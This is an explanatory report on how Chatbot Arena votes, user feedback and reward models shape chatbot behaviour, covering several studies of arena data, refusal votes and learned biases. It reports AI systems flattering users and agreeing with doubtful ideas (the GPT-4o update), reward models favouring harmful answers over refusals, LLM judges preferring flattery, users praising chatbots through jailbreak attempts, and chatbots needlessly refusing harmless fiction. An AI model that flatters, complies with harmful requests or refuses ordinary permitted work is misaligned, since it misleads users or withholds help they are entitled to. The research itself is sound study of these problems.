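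A reward model should be most accurate on prompts like those it was trained on, because it has to extrapolate to unfamiliar ones. For example, it may learn from programming questions that people like long answers with lots of headings, then give such answers high scores when someone wants comfort after a bad day.

A developer would normally discover such errors by testing, but only if the test contains the unfamiliar prompts. Let e(t) be the reward model's error rate on prompts of type t, and w(t) that type's share of the prompts. Then

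error in the target population = sum of w_target(t) · e(t)

error on the test = sum of w_test(t) · e(t)

Suppose practical questions make up 10% of a site's prompts, and a reward model picks the wrong answer on 35% of them and on 20% of all other prompts. Its error rate on a test set drawn from the site would be 21.5%. If half of the target population's prompts are practical questions, its error rate there would be 27.5%.

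Now suppose the developer trains on more prompts from the site, and the error on the common kinds falls to 15% while the error on practical questions stays the same. The test error falls by 4.5 points, to 17%, but the error for the target population falls by only 2.5 points, to 25%. If nobody on the site had asked practical questions, the reward model could have guessed at random on them without affecting the test result.

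How serious this is depends on how well reward models generalise. They are built on language models trained on a wide variety of text, so their performance may often drop only slightly on unfamiliar prompts. But a test drawn from the same site as the training prompts cannot measure that drop.

Several well-known chatbot tests take their prompts from the same sites as the training data. Zhao and colleagues held back 14,743 WildChat conversations for one of these tests, WildBench. This keeps the test conversations out of the public training data, but both sets come from the same site, the same period and possibly many of the same users. Wang and colleagues trained on WildChat prompts and then tested the resulting chatbots on WildBench and Arena-Hard. Their reward models also beat earlier ones by about 10 percentage points on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, so the evidence for their data does not come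 only from tests built from these sites.

Developers check for overlap between training and test data by looking for copies. The Tülu team counted a test prompt as compromised if more than half of its tokens were in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. The team removed 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations because they overlapped with its safety tests. It also tried comparing meanings with an embedding model, but found it hard to tell a reworded copy from a prompt that merely came from a similar distribution. Training and test prompts from a shared source are similar in distribution, and this similarity remains after copies are removed.

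### The training experiment in "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Singh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how arena data affects a model. Their paper is mainly about whether the arena treats companies equally, and they criticise it for letting some companies test many versions of a model privately. The lead researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena and had complained that one of them appeared in too few battles.

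A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt that Chatbot Arena sends to that model. It can also request 20% of the data from its models' battles, including the votes. Singh and colleagues asked how much an advantage in data could help a company.

The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with identical settings. The share of training data that came from arena battles was 0% for one copy, 30% for another and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematical and coding data. Each copy trained for about 1,300 steps of 128 examples, and the researchers did not tune the settings to improve the results.

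They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam from another source that covers many academic subjects.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on arena data more than doubled the win rate, a relative gain of 112%. Nearly three quarters of that gain was already present in the copy trained with 30% arena data. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so chance in the choice of prompts cannot explain the main result. However, the researchers trained only one copy of the model per mixture. MMLU scores fell slightly but not steadily, since the copy with the most arena data scored higher than the one with 30%.

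Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were "highly specific" to the arena and did not carry over to other tasks. MMLU is weak evidence for this because it tests academic knowledge, which a model mostly acquires before fine-tuning. Arena data might leave that knowledge unchanged and still improve conversations with many kinds of people. A better comparison would use open-ended prompts from a different population, such as those that HUMAINE's paid participants wrote.

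The experiment also does not separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers. The arena data consisted of samples from battles, and a model that imitates the answers in them could learn a style that GPT-4o favors, whatever the prompts were about. The researchers trained chatbots by imitation, so the result is not direct evidence about reward models.

#### Repeated prompts

Singh and colleagues found that many of the prompts the arena collects each day repeat earlier ones, which could make the arena easier to prepare for. They examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month eliminated an average of 20.1% of the prompts, with a high of 26.5% in March.

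Prompts also recur from one month to the next. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting very similar ones. A company with a large sample of one month's prompts therefore already has some of the next month's, though the overlap is modest.

The mix of prompts changes considerably over longer periods. In the battles that Singh and colleagues compiled, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Prompts from the arena's first year, more than three quarters of which were in English, are a poor guide even to what its later visitors asked.

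#### The arena team's reply

Arena objected to the claim of a 112% gain, pointing out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, with no human votes. It called Arena-Hard "not representative of Chatbot Arena". Singh, Nan and colleagues still presented the result at NeurIPS later in 2025, describing it as a gain on Arena-Hard.

The objection is correct that the copies' effect on real voters is unknown, because nobody entered the three copies in the arena. The 112% gain in win rate was also measured against one opponent, so it doesn't imply a gain of the same size in arena score. But the copies with arena data would probably have done better with voters too, since the arena's operators published Arena-Hard, and Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between its results and the arena's rankings. The size of that improvement is harder to estimate, because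 a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on data that resembles the test.

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) distinguishes training on the test set, which is cheating, from training on the test task. A company that uses arena data to learn to please arena visitors is doing the second, and those visitors do get answers they prefer. To address the unfairness between companies, Dominguez-Olmedo proposes releasing all of the data so that everyone can train on it equally.

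That would make the leaderboard fairer but would not reduce self-selection. If every company trained on the same visitors' prompts, every model would improve most on those visitors' questions, and comparing the models on Arena-Hard would not show how much they had improved for other people.

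## What reward models learn from the votes

A developer who wants a chatbot to give answers that voters prefer has to train it on the votes, since prompts alone don't record what people liked. Researchers have trained chatbots on arena votes several times since 2023. The chatbots became better at ordinary conversation but much worse on safety tests, and researchers disagree about how much the voters are to blame.

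### The first model trained on votes

Zheng and colleagues left the votes out of LMSYS-Chat-1M but used some of them in an experiment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which they called Upvote-7B, to imitate the answers in 39,000 upvoted conversations with open models. For comparison, they trained a second copy, HighQuality-7B, on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

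| Model | Training conversations | MMLU (%) | MT-bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 42.4 | 3.95 |
| Upvote-7B | upvoted answers from open models | 45.0 | 5.86 |
| HighQuality-7B | answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models | 47.7 | 6.03 |
| Vicuna-7B | ShareGPT | 49.8 | 6.17 |

Upvote-7B did worse than the copy trained on better models' answers, and Zheng and colleagues attributed this to the quality of the open models' answers. That is plausible, because voters could only pick the better of the two answers shown, and in 2023 both were often poor. Upvote-7B was also trained on less text (19 million tokens against 33 million).

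The experiment does not show whether the votes helped. Testing that would have required a third copy trained on open models' answers that nobody had upvoted. Imitation also wastes information because it leaves the losing answers out of training.

### Arena votes in a comparison of 14 datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used both answers in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a separate copy of Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI, on each of 14 preference datasets. Two of these were releases of Chatbot Arena votes.

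They used a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. It keeps the reward model's loss but replaces each answer's score with

score = β · log(Pr_new(answer | prompt) / Pr_old(answer | prompt))

Pr_old is the probability that the original chatbot would write the answer, and Pr_new is the probability after training. To reduce the loss, the chatbot must become more likely to write the chosen answers and less likely to write the rejected ones. The constant β controls how far these probabilities may move from the original chatbot's.

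The researchers removed ties from the arena data. They also removed conversations with more than one turn, because visitors vote on the whole conversation and the two models' conversations diverge after the first answer. The table shows some of their results. Higher scores are better on every scale.

| Training data | Comparisons | Safety | Instruction following | Average of six skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
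| None (original Tülu 2) | 0 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Arena votes, 2023 release | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Arena votes, 2024 release | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| HH-RLHF, paid raters | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| SHP-2, upvotes on Reddit and Stack Exchange | 500,000 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4's ratings | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Training on the arena votes lowered the chatbot's safety score by 24 to 34 points. None of the other 12 datasets lowered it below 89.5. Ivison and colleagues concluded that the arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers.

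By these tests, the arena's voters were good judges of most things except whether a chatbot should refuse. Their votes improved the chatbot's instruction following, a category that includes tests of general chat, more than any other dataset tested except UltraFeedback. The 2023 votes also raised its average score on the five skills other than safety from 49.8 to 52.2, while HH-RLHF raised it to 51.1 with nearly eight times as many comparisons.

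#### How much of the damage comes from the voters

The other datasets suggest that the cause is more complicated than the kind of person who visits an arena. The upvotes in SHP-2 also came from unpaid people who chose to take part, yet they barely changed the safety score. Those people were rating comments written by humans, so they rarely had to choose between a refusal and a harmful answer.

Prompts from real users may lower safety slightly, regardless of who judges the responses. Ivison and colleagues also trained on separate parts of UltraFeedback, which takes its prompts from several collections. GPT-4 made all the judgments, but the part with ShareGPT prompts still gave the lowest safety score, 87.5. That is a drop of about four points, far smaller than the drop with the arena votes.

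HH-RLHF also has many harmful prompts, but for some pairs its raters had to pick the more harmful answer, which then counted as the rejected one. Arena visitors have no such instructions and judge answers to their own requests. The safety loss therefore probably comes from the combination of harmful prompts and judges who wanted them answered.

#### Training through a reward model

Ivison and colleagues also trained a reward model on the 2023 votes and used it to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the chatbot to maximise

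average score − β · (distance from the original chatbot)

The second term penalises the chatbot for drifting too far from its original behaviour. With the same 20,465 votes, the safety score fell to 79.4 instead of 67.3, about half the loss, and instruction following improved nearly as much (49.7).

One possible reason is that PPO only rewards answers the chatbot itself writes. If Tülu 2 nearly always refuses a dangerous request, there are few harmful answers for the reward model to reward. DPO trains directly on other models' harmful answers whenever visitors preferred them. Both methods still made the chatbot less safe.

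For their largest reward models, the researchers combined six datasets that had done well in the comparison. They did not include the arena votes.

### Reversing 1,000 votes

Movva and colleagues published an experiment in October 2025 that traced the problem to particular votes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on two releases of arena data, which together held about 240,000 battles before filtering. As in their other analyses, they kept only English prompts without an objectively correct answer. They then tested the model on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores the best answer highest.

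On the safety questions, the reward model was right 8.9% of the time, while guessing would have scored 25%. A model that had learned nothing about safety should do about as well as guessing, so this one had learned to score unsafe answers above safe ones.

The researchers then ranked the pairs by how strongly they showed the refusal feature found by the autoencoder, which was linked to a 31-point lower win rate. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs and retrained the reward model. With 1,000 pairs swapped, the retrained model was right on 46.2% of the safety questions. Its accuracy on the other parts of the test, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

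#### Why so few votes matter

A thousand pairs are a small part of the data, but the rest contains little evidence about refusals. Reversing a vote also has a larger effect than deleting it, as shown by a made-up example that starts with 2,000 similar pairs in which the refusal lost 1,800 times.

| Change to the data | Refusal wins | Refusal loses | Score of refusal minus score of other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
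| None | 200 | 1,800 | −2.20 |
| Delete 1,000 of the losses | 200 | 800 | −1.39 |
| Reverse 1,000 of the losses | 1,200 | 800 | +0.41 |

The reward model would still favour the harmful answer after the deletion, but it would favour the refusal after the reversal. A developer who only wants to keep the model from learning anything about refusals from the votes would have to delete nearly all such pairs.

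#### From the reward model to the chatbot

A better reward model does not always produce a better chatbot. Ivison and colleagues compared two reward models of the same size on the safety part of the original RewardBench. The model trained only on UltraFeedback scored 52.2, and the one trained on their six-dataset mixture scored 85.9.

They then had Tülu 2 write 16 answers to each question and let each reward model pick the best. On XSTest, a test of when a chatbot should refuse, the selected answers scored 84.6 with the first reward model and 86.2 with the second, while Tülu 2 scored 85.3 without a reward model. The two sets of selected answers were less than two points apart, although the reward models themselves had differed by 34 points.

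The correction by Movva and colleagues might therefore change a finished chatbot less than the jump from 8.9% to 46.2% suggests. But neither of these two reward models was worse than guessing, unlike the arena model. The fall in Tülu 2's safety score suggests that a reward model that favours harmful answers could do more damage than a mediocre one.

#### The effect on the leaderboard

Movva and colleagues also recalculated the scores of 30 models after reversing the same kind of votes. Sixteen scores changed by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places. Models near the top tended to lose the most points, which the researchers took as a sign that these models refuse less often.

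To gain 112 points, a model that wins half its battles would have to win about 66% of them, so roughly one in six of its results would have to change. Reversing 1,000 votes can change that many only because the filtered data has few battles for each model. It would have a much smaller effect on Arena's full leaderboard, which also counts votes on code, mathematics and other languages.

The result still shows that refusals can greatly affect a model's rank in open-ended English conversation. A company that makes its chatbot decline more requests should expect it to drop in that ranking, even if its other answers are just as good.

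### Whether votes against refusals are mistakes

Movva and colleagues call votes against refusals misaligned because the pairs with the strongest refusals mostly involved toxic requests. The opposing view is that chatbots often refuse harmless requests, and that users can fairly vote against those refusals.

The researchers print excerpts from four such pairs, and all four are requests for fiction:

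- The first asks for a cartoon script that dwells on the digestive troubles of a character who is a child.
- In the second, the user wants a story "with no euphemisms" about a character from the anime *Neon Genesis Evangelion* who works as an escort. She is 14 in the original series.
- The third is a follow-up request about a forbidden relationship, which the winning answer turns into a woman's attraction to her dog.
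- In the last, the only survivor of a plane crash gives an interview and hints that she ate the other passengers.

A company could reasonably decline the first three, especially the second. The fourth is ordinary dark comedy that a magazine might print, so the refusal seems overcautious. None of the four is a request for help hurting anyone. The excerpts suggest that the 1,000 reversed votes include both bad votes and fair complaints, but four are too few to show how many there are of each.

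#### Evidence from the safety scores

The tests that Ivison and colleagues used bear on this question, because their safety score also penalises needless refusals. Half of it comes from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that merely look dangerous. The score combines precision P, the share of the chatbot's refusals that were justified, with recall R, the share of unsafe prompts that it refused:

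F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A chatbot that refuses 180 of the unsafe prompts and 20 of the safe ones scores 0.90. If it learned from the votes to stop refusing safe prompts, its score would rise to 0.95. If it instead refused half as many of each, 90 unsafe and 10 safe, its score would fall to 0.60.

If arena votes had mainly taught Tülu 2 to stop refusing needlessly, this half of the score should have risen. The overall score instead fell by 24 to 34 points, so the votes must also have taught it to do things it should not. The other half comes from ToxiGen, which measures how often a chatbot writes hateful text about particular groups. The combined figure does not show which half fell more.

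#### Evidence from other judges

Some judges other than arena visitors also prefer answers that break content guidelines. In the Tülu 3 preference data, where GPT-4o made most of the judgments, Movva and colleagues found that answers fulfilling a request against those guidelines had a win rate 10 percentage points higher. Safety was not among GPT-4o's four criteria, and refusals score poorly on helpfulness and instruction-following.

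In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training, fulfilling a harmful request lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. A dataset's purpose and the questions its judges answer seem to matter at least as much as who the judges are. If an arena asked visitors to vote separately on helpfulness and safety, the same crowd might vote quite differently.

#### Whose judgment should count

Users can judge whether an answer was useful to them, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the chatbot should have helped, because any harm may fall on someone else. If a user votes for an answer explaining how to break into a neighbour's house, the vote reflects the user's satisfaction but not the neighbour's interests, so the developer has a good reason to overrule it. That reason is much weaker when the user asks for a gruesome story that only they will read.

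Reversing the labels treats fair complaints about needless refusals the same as votes against justified refusals. It replaces the voter's judgment with the developer's, so the altered data no longer records what people preferred. If 200 of the 1,000 reversed votes were fair complaints, the reward model would be trained on 200 examples that favour needless refusals. Accuracy on a safety test does not rule this out, so a developer should also count refusals of harmless prompts before and after the change.

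A more transparent approach would be to leave such pairs out of the reward model's training data and write separate rules for what the chatbot should refuse. People could then criticize the rules, whereas a changed label among thousands of votes is nearly impossible to notice.

### Praise and complaints in ordinary conversations

Users also judge answers without voting, by writing things like "great job" or "that's wrong" in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Neither dataset contains votes, so follow-up messages are the closest thing to a record of what their users liked.

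The researchers first labelled 109 conversations by hand. Complaints and requests to improve an answer were common, especially late in a conversation, while praise was rare. An earlier study had picked the LMSYS conversations because they contained feedback, so feedback would be less common in the full dataset.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback on a larger scale. When they tested it on whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

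#### What users praised

From each dataset, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 at random. In both datasets, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with improper requests.

In the LMSYS data, the praised prompts were the most poorly written. Many were jailbreak attempts in which the user encouraged the chatbot to continue. In such a conversation, "well done" is a way to get more harmful text and is weak evidence that the answer was good. In WildChat, praise followed the best-written prompts. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore train a chatbot to behave differently depending on which site the data came from.

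Refusals do not explain most complaints. They made up about 2.5% of the sampled answers in the LMSYS data and less than 1% in WildChat, and they were no more common before a complaint than elsewhere. This is compatible with refusals doing so badly in the arena votes, because an arena visitor sees the refusal next to another answer and can vote against it with one click. Someone chatting with a single model can reword the request or leave, which might not count as a complaint.

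#### Training on the feedback

Liu and colleagues trained two small chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on this feedback in several ways. The simplest method made praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. In the others, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to 20,000 prompts and the chatbots learned to imitate them. The table gives the results for WildChat, with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench has short questions written by experts, while WildBench has longer ones from real users.

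| Training on WildChat | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints directly | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

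Training directly on users' praise and complaints hardly helped Vicuna. It helped Mistral, which started with much lower scores, but new answers to random prompts helped more on both tests. Replacing the old answers with ones from a better model helped more than knowing what users had thought of the old ones. Zheng and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about Upvote-7B two years earlier.

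Training a chatbot on the content of complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but poor ones on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggested that such training teaches the chatbot to guess at unstated wishes, which could hurt its answers when a prompt already states what the user wants. Poor detection of feedback must also have weakened the results, since many of the supposed complaints were ordinary messages.

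### Formatting, length and flattery

Reward models favor some of the traits that critics often blame on arena votes, which include length, heavy formatting and flattery in chatbot answers. They can learn these preferences without any arena votes.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a public dataset. They list HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard among its sources, but not Chatbot Arena, which they use mainly as a source of test questions.

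To isolate one trait at a time, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to contain more of that trait, for example more technical jargon. They then had it rewrite the result to reverse the change, so that both versions were GPT-4o's rewrites and differed mainly in the trait. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the reward models' choices.

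The reward models disagreed with the majority in about 39% of cases across the five traits:

- **Structure.** They preferred answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked those answers about as much, so disagreement was low (around 15%).
- **Length.** They chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time, more often than people did.
- **Jargon and vagueness.** They disagreed with people more than half the time, usually because they preferred the answer that was full of technical terms or broad claims.
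- **Flattery.** They chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did.

The last result is a reason not to assume that every reward model favours flattery. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judges, they picked the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human votes with a language model's judgments to avoid flattery could therefore end up with more of it.

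The arena votes that Movva and colleagues studied also show little sign that voters prefer flattery. None of the 22 features they could describe was about praising or agreeing with the user. This is weak evidence, because a method that finds only a few dozen features could easily miss one that is rare or mixed up with general friendliness.

#### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons to find where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one of the two answers had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. They argued that reward models exaggerate such patterns, since the models chose lists far more often than that on the test pairs.

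Part of the increase follows from arithmetic. A preference of 65.5% corresponds to a score difference of log(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64. A reward model that had learned this preference perfectly would add 0.64 to the score of every answer with a list. If two answers were otherwise equal, it would therefore score the one with the list higher 100% of the time.

Training a chatbot on the scores can go further. If PPO reached its best possible result, the new chatbot's probabilities would be

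Pr_new(answer) ∝ Pr_old(answer) · exp(score / β)

Ivison and colleagues mostly used a β of 0.05. If 60% of voters like lists, the score difference is 0.405, and training would multiply the odds of writing a list by exp(0.405 / 0.05), or about 3,300. A chatbot that used lists in half its answers would end up using them in nearly every answer. Developers stop training long before this point, but the training still makes lists more common.

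Self-selection thus matters more for a chatbot trained on the votes than for a leaderboard. If voters split 60 to 40 on a question of style, a leaderboard shows a modest lead for the majority's preference, while training can make the chatbot follow that preference in almost every response. A crowd that split 40 to 60 could produce a chatbot with the opposite habit.

#### Attempts to remove the biases

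Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases by adding training pairs in which the losing answer was a wordier, vaguer or otherwise exaggerated version of the original. They mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the reward models from adapting too much to the artificial pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their overall accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

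Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favored it less than people did and the training widened that gap. As with the reversed votes on refusals, a correction can overshoot if the developer assumes that a trait is always bad.

Voters and language-model judges can favour different features of an analysis. In *DSArena*, a newer arena, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people who uploaded their own data and compared two complete analyses of it. On a sample of 500 pairs, people chose the report with more figures 13 percentage points more often than three language-model judges did on average, and the report with more pages 11 points more often. The judges leaned towards analyses that used more tools and produced more files.

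Voters may prefer analyses with more figures because the figures make them clearer, or only because they make them look thorough. Sun and colleagues found that voters cited completeness more often than any other reason, which fits either explanation. The researchers offer the votes for training reward models, and developers who use them will have to decide whether to keep this preference.

### Two cases from company practice

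The best-known failure of training on user feedback occurred in ChatGPT, not in an arena. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the updated model began to flatter users and agree with doubtful ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

On 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Users in a small trial before the release had liked the model, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was off.

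Several changes were released at once, so the statement does not show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. Still, the case suggests that a company can run into this problem even with feedback from its own customers, who are far more varied than the arena's early visitors. Rating is also voluntary, and people do it right after reading an answer, before they have found out whether the advice was any good. Making the arena more representative would not fix this timing problem.

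The other case is the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high arena score for Maverick and noted that the score came from an experimental version optimised for conversation. Within days, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human preferences. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the public version to the arena, where it ranked far lower.

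Meta did not explain in detail how it tuned the experimental version, so outsiders can't tell whether arena votes were part of its training data. Even if they weren't, the votes could have shaped the model. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the arena before the release, and a company that keeps the variant voters like best is using their votes as a reward signal.

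The five-place drop that Movva and colleagues found for Llama 4 Maverick suggests that part of its success came from battles in which the other model refused. Their data seems to contain the experimental version, judging by the March date in the model's name. That version's longer and more enthusiastic answers probably helped too, and reversing the votes on refusals would not remove that advantage.
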